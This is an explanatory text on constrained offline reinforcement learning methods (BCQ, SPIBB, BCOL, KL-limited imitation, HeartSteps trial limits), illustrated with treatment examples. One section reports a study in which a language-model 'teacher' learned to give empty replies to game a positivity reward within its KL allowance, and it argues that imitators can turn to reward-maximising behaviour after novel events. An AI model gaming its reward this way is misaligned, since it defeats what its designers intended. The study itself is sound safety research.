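Suppose only two patients in the record were in a certain state, and one received treatment A and the other B. Each treatment then has an estimated probability of 0.5, so both easily pass BCQ's threshold, although each Q̂ is estimated from a single patient. If the true value of both treatments in this state is 0.2, the higher of the two estimates is 0.76 on average.

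A patient can reach a rare state even if every choice along the way is common. If doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of ten visits, any given sequence of choices occurs in about one of every 1,024 patients. Suppose each sequence leaves the patient in a different state, and all sequences are equally good. In a record of 1,000 patients, the sequence with the best results would look about 3 standard deviations better than it is, and BCQ would choose it for every patient.

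*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates such failures in two small problems. In a ten-step problem with two options, BCQ with a threshold often failed to find the best policy because it relied on values from rarely visited states. BEAR's theoretical version is the same algorithm when states and actions are finite, so it failed too. In the other problem, SPIBB failed when it had to estimate β. SPIBB copies β when it counts too few records, but if there are only two patients, its estimate of β comes from those same two. More data at first made the earlier methods worse in this problem, because rare events began to appear in the record, and the methods recovered only when the record became very large.

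The remedy is to apply the threshold to the state and the action together. Let μ̂(s,a) be the estimated share of all records that contain action a in state s. The filter and the new training target are

ζ(s,a) = 1 if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise,

y = r + γ · max ζ(s′,a′) · Q̂(s′,a′).

With 10,000 records and b = 0.001, a state-treatment pair needs ten records to pass. In the state with 100 visits, A and B pass and C fails, so the program prescribes B, as BCQ did. In the state with two visits, both treatments fail and get a value of 0, which lowers the estimated value of plans that lead there.

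Zero is a cautious value only if returns can't be negative, which Liu and colleagues assume. The filter also can't rank the actions once a patient is in a state where every action fails the filter, because their values are all equal. In such a state, SPIBB would copy the doctors if it were given β.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy that seldom leaves the well-recorded pairs. The record therefore only has to cover one good policy, whereas earlier theory generally required it to cover every policy. The largest statistical error in the bound is proportional to 1/(b√n), where n is the number of records. For problems with finitely many states, they suggest b = n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of records needed for a reliable estimate. This makes the error term proportional to √n/n₀, so the bound gets looser as the record grows unless the designer also raises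 n₀.

The researchers tested the filter on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, using 10,000 steps from a nearly optimal player that acted at random 10% to 90% of the time. The filter was the only method that beat both cloning and ordinary Q-learning at every level of randomness. The comparison included SPIBB and BCQ with a threshold, but not the full version of BEAR. They reported each method at its best threshold, after trying three values for the filter and two for BCQ.

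For the hopping robot, they added a filter on states to the continuous version of BCQ. It ignores the estimated value of any next state whose estimated density is among the lowest 2% in the record. On 100,000 steps from a noisy expert, ordinary BCQ at first did better than cloning, but then its performance collapsed. Adding the filter prevented this. Since the two programs were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that values from rare states caused the collapse, though it comes from one robot and five training runs.

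### Small departures over a long task

Probability ratios multiply from visit to visit, so a limit of 1.5 on each choice allows a sequence of ten choices to become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely. The policy could then follow a sequence with one patient in 17 that the doctors followed with one in 1,000, and the record may contain few examples of the states along it. Limits on total variation have the same weakness. If a policy departs from the doctors' choice in 5% of decisions, about 40% of patients have at least one departure in ten visits.

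Tightening the limit at every visit would reduce this drift but would also rule out a large change at the one visit where it might help most. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) instead limits the number of departures from β. Its method, BCOL, gives the policy a budget of B steps at which it may choose differently from β and requires it to follow β at all others. The size of each departure is unrestricted, so the policy can change a great deal in a few states and not at all elsewhere. A single penalty weight doesn't allow this when the data vary unevenly.

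The Q-value now depends on the remaining budget, b. The value of the next state is

V(s′,b) = max { max Q̂(s′,b−1,a′), Σ β(a′|s′) · Q̂(s′,b,a′) } if b > 0,

and only the second term if b = 0. The first term spends one unit of the budget on the action with the highest estimate. The second follows the doctors and saves the budget for later. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated updates with exact values lead to the best policy within the budget. When the program runs, it makes the same comparison at each step and keeps track of what it has spent.

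Suppose doctors choose plans X and Y equally often, and Y is worth 0.50. X again leads to the state with treatments A, B and C, where C's estimate is too high, and γ = 0.9. With a budget of one, the program could depart at the first visit and always choose Y, for an estimated value of 0.50. It does better by its own estimates if it follows the doctors first and then prescribes C to the patients on plan X:

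0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.655.

The true value of this policy is 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the doctors' policy. With a budget of two, the program would choose X and then C for everybody, which has a true value of 0.18. The smaller budget limits the damage, but the program uses it where the estimated gain is largest, and overestimates produce large estimated gains.

A budget could therefore work well with a ratio limit. If a policy could depart from the reference at most three times, with a ratio limit of 1.5, no sequence of actions would be more than 3.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, however long the treatment lasted.

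Liu and colleagues tested BCOL on D4RL with two underlying algorithms, SAC and TD3:

| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, six datasets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 | 566.9 |
| TD3+BC | 669.2 | 171.3 | 840.2 |
| BCOL with TD3 | 685.6 | 187.7 | 873.3 |
| CQL | 713.0 | 352.9 | 1065.9 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 1070.4 |
| BCOL with SAC | 746.0 | 396.0 | 1142.0 |

Each version of BCOL beat the penalty methods built on the same algorithm. Liu and colleagues also claim a higher locomotion total than any earlier method, but their table lists higher totals for RAMBO (753.1) and ARMOR (788.6), which learn a model of the environment.

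With a budget of one departure per episode of up to 1,000 steps, BCOL with SAC scored about as well as IQL on locomotion, and with ten it beat most earlier methods. The researchers conclude that these tasks favour imitation. But cloning alone scored only 466.7, so either a single departure adds more than 200 points or BCOL's own clone is much better than the one in the table, whose scores come from another paper.

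Choosing where to depart mattered too. Performance fell when the researchers trained an ordinary offline policy and followed it at B randomly chosen steps, and when they trained the policy with the budget but placed the departures at random during the test. AntMaze needed a larger budget, and 50 was the best of the three values they tried.

BCOL never exceeds its budget when it runs, but the budget applies to departures from the clone, which is an estimate of β. If the clone makes a mistake that no doctor would make, following it uses none of the budget.

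### When the reference policy is an estimate

Laroche and colleagues assumed that SPIBB has access to the doctors' exact probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces them with the recorded frequencies. In a state missing from the record, it gives every action the same probability. With three treatments, C would have a probability of one third in such a state, almost seven times the doctors' usual rate.

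Their theorem adds the following term to the loss that SPIBB's guarantee allows:

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ).

R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step, and N is the number of recorded episodes. The guarantee's failure probability rises by 2δ′. In the earlier problem with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes if R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05. Longer episodes don't make up for having fewer of them, because the steps within an episode depend on one another.

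No choice of threshold reduces this term, since even a program that changes nothing would copy the wrong policy. Simão and colleagues point out that without the term, anyone could take an empty record, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee. Their proof also has an informal step, which applies SPIBB's guarantee as if the estimated policy had produced the record, although the estimate is calculated from that record.

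On randomly generated problems, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated policy than with the true one. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour good actions, and that the program can plan around states where they favour bad ones. In the worst 1% of runs with small records, however, SPIBB did little better than the clone.

The loss was clearer in the helicopter task, where the researchers trained a neural network to clone the recorded policy. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size. The table gives the average score and the score that 99% of runs exceeded.

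| Method | 3,000 steps: average | 3,000 steps: 99% exceed | 10,000 steps: average | 10,000 steps: 99% exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Neural clone | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true β | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true β | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
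| RaMDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |

With 3,000 steps, using the clone reduced SPIBB's average improvement over the recorded policy from 0.58 to 0.02. Soft-SPIBB still improved on the recorded policy by 0.21, although it started from a much worse clone. RaMDP needs no estimate of β, but it was far less reliable.

Liu and colleagues compared POELA with a threshold on an estimated β for one sepsis patient. The two rules allowed quite different treatments, and neither was always stricter.

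### Imitators in new situations

A large record may still not solve the problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training a model to imitate people only makes KL(people‖model) small. Like a limit on KL(β‖π), this still lets the model take actions that people never take. If doctors never prescribe treatment D but the clone prescribes it 1% of the time, a policy identical to the clone has zero KL divergence from the clone but infinite KL divergence from the doctors.

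Cohen and colleagues then analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of people's behaviour and initially gives more weight to models with shorter programs. Suppose a simple event occurs for the first time. Each model has an altered version that makes identical predictions until this event and afterwards predicts whatever behaviour brings a nearly maximal reward. The two models fit all earlier data equally well. If the alteration adds 30 bits to the program, the altered models keep at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total weight. A policy that switches to maximising the reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, over the rest of its life.

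The bound holds even if the people being imitated would never behave this way, and it doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. With more data, the simplest remaining unprecedented event becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result shows only that such a policy exists, and no real system can run the idealised imitator.

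The researchers therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that had been trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and they trained a second to play a teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The researchers limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

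With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and shorter turns left room for more replies. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more, because the original model also gave silence a high probability once a conversation had gone silent. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, a separate model, chose the original teacher over the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat version in 85%.

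If an outcome has probability p under the reference policy, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least −log p from the reference. Ten nats are therefore enough to make a type of conversation certain when it occurs once in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained policy was probably further from real people than from the reference model. A quantilizer over whole conversations with q = 0.01 would have kept the probability of this type of conversation below one in 220.

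Making the conversations longer without raising the total divergence allowed left silence about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and made it more frequent under the 20-nat limit. A lower average divergence per token therefore gave no protection against silence. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is itself a simple behaviour, so the result doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple.

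Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every plausible model and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose two models of the doctors remain, and they give actions A, B and C probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.40, 0). The imitator uses (0.60, 0.25, 0), which adds up to 0.85, and asks a doctor for help the other 15% of the time.

If the true policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the doctors do. A KL limit or an upper limit on the probability ratio is then at least as strict relative to the imitator as it is relative to the doctors. In a new state, Simão and colleagues' estimate gives every treatment the same probability, while the pessimistic imitator would probably ask for help.

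In theory, requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks may all miss the same possibility.

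### Lower limits and known harms

Upper limits relative to β fail when the estimate of β is too high, but lower limits can cause harm even when every estimate is right. Suppose a much larger record shows beyond doubt that treatment C is harmful. With c_min = 0.5, RBI must still prescribe it with probability at least 0.025. At that minimum, 22% of patients would receive C at least once over ten visits to this state.

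RBI's lower limit guards against errors in a small record, so it is no longer needed once the evidence is strong. The limit can differ between actions, so the designer can set it to zero for C and keep it for A and B. SPIBB's Π_b rule automatically lifts its requirement for an action once that action has enough records.

Some health trials set lower limits on purpose, to find out afterwards whether a treatment worked. HeartSteps, which Liao, Greenewald and colleagues describe in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), is a phone app that encourages people to walk. At five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. The first trial, with 37 inactive adults over 42 days, always used a probability of 0.30. The second was a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. It used a learning algorithm to adapt the probability to each person but kept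 it within fixed limits:

π = min(0.8, max(0.1, π̃)),

where π̃ is the probability that the algorithm would otherwise use. These limits apply to the probability itself and don't refer to a behaviour policy. If the user is available at all 450 decision times, the app can be expected to send at least 45 suggestions and to stay silent at least 90 times.

Liao and colleagues give two reasons for the limits. Later analyses often weight each observation by the inverse of its probability, so a minimum of 0.1 keeps the weight of a sent suggestion at or below 10, whereas a minimum of 0.001 would allow 1,000. The app also has to keep learning, because the first trial showed that the effect of suggestions fades. For safety, the app ignores the lower limit and sends nothing when sensors indicate that the user may be driving.

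Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, calculate how wide the range can be. They want a trial to have enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. With a fixed probability π of sending a suggestion, the information about its effect is proportional to π(1 − π), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Enough power requires π(1 − π) ≥ Δ, so the limits are

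π_min = (1 − √(1 − 4Δ))/2 and π_max = (1 + √(1 − 4Δ))/2.

If the effect is the same for everyone at all times, Δ = cσ²/(NTδ²), where N is the number of users, T is the number of decisions per user, δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 80% power with a 5% chance of a false positive, c is about 7.85. With 20 users, 90 decisions each and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the limits are about 0.12 and 0.88. For an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, they narrow to about 0.26 and 0.74. For an effect of 0.10, Δ is above 0.25, and the trial is too small whatever probabilities it uses.

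Yao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that stays between the limits reaches the desired power as the number of users grows. The proof assumes that the designers have the right model of the effect and the noise. If they overestimate the effect, they will set the limits too wide.

The researchers tested this in 1,000 runs of a HeartSteps simulation with 20 users over 90 days. The learning algorithms reached the target of 80% power only with limits. Always using a probability of 0.5 gave the highest power but the least walking. For one algorithm, BOSE, the limits reduced users' walking by about 100 steps a day. The guarantee was less robust when the analysis left out an important feature of the effect, and one method's power fell to about 40%.

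A loss of 100 steps a day is easy to accept in exchange for learning whether the app works. It would not be acceptable to set the same minimum probability for a treatment already known to damage the kidneys. Where the options are safe enough, a trial like this also makes later offline learning easier, because the app logs the exact probability of every choice and nobody has to estimate β.
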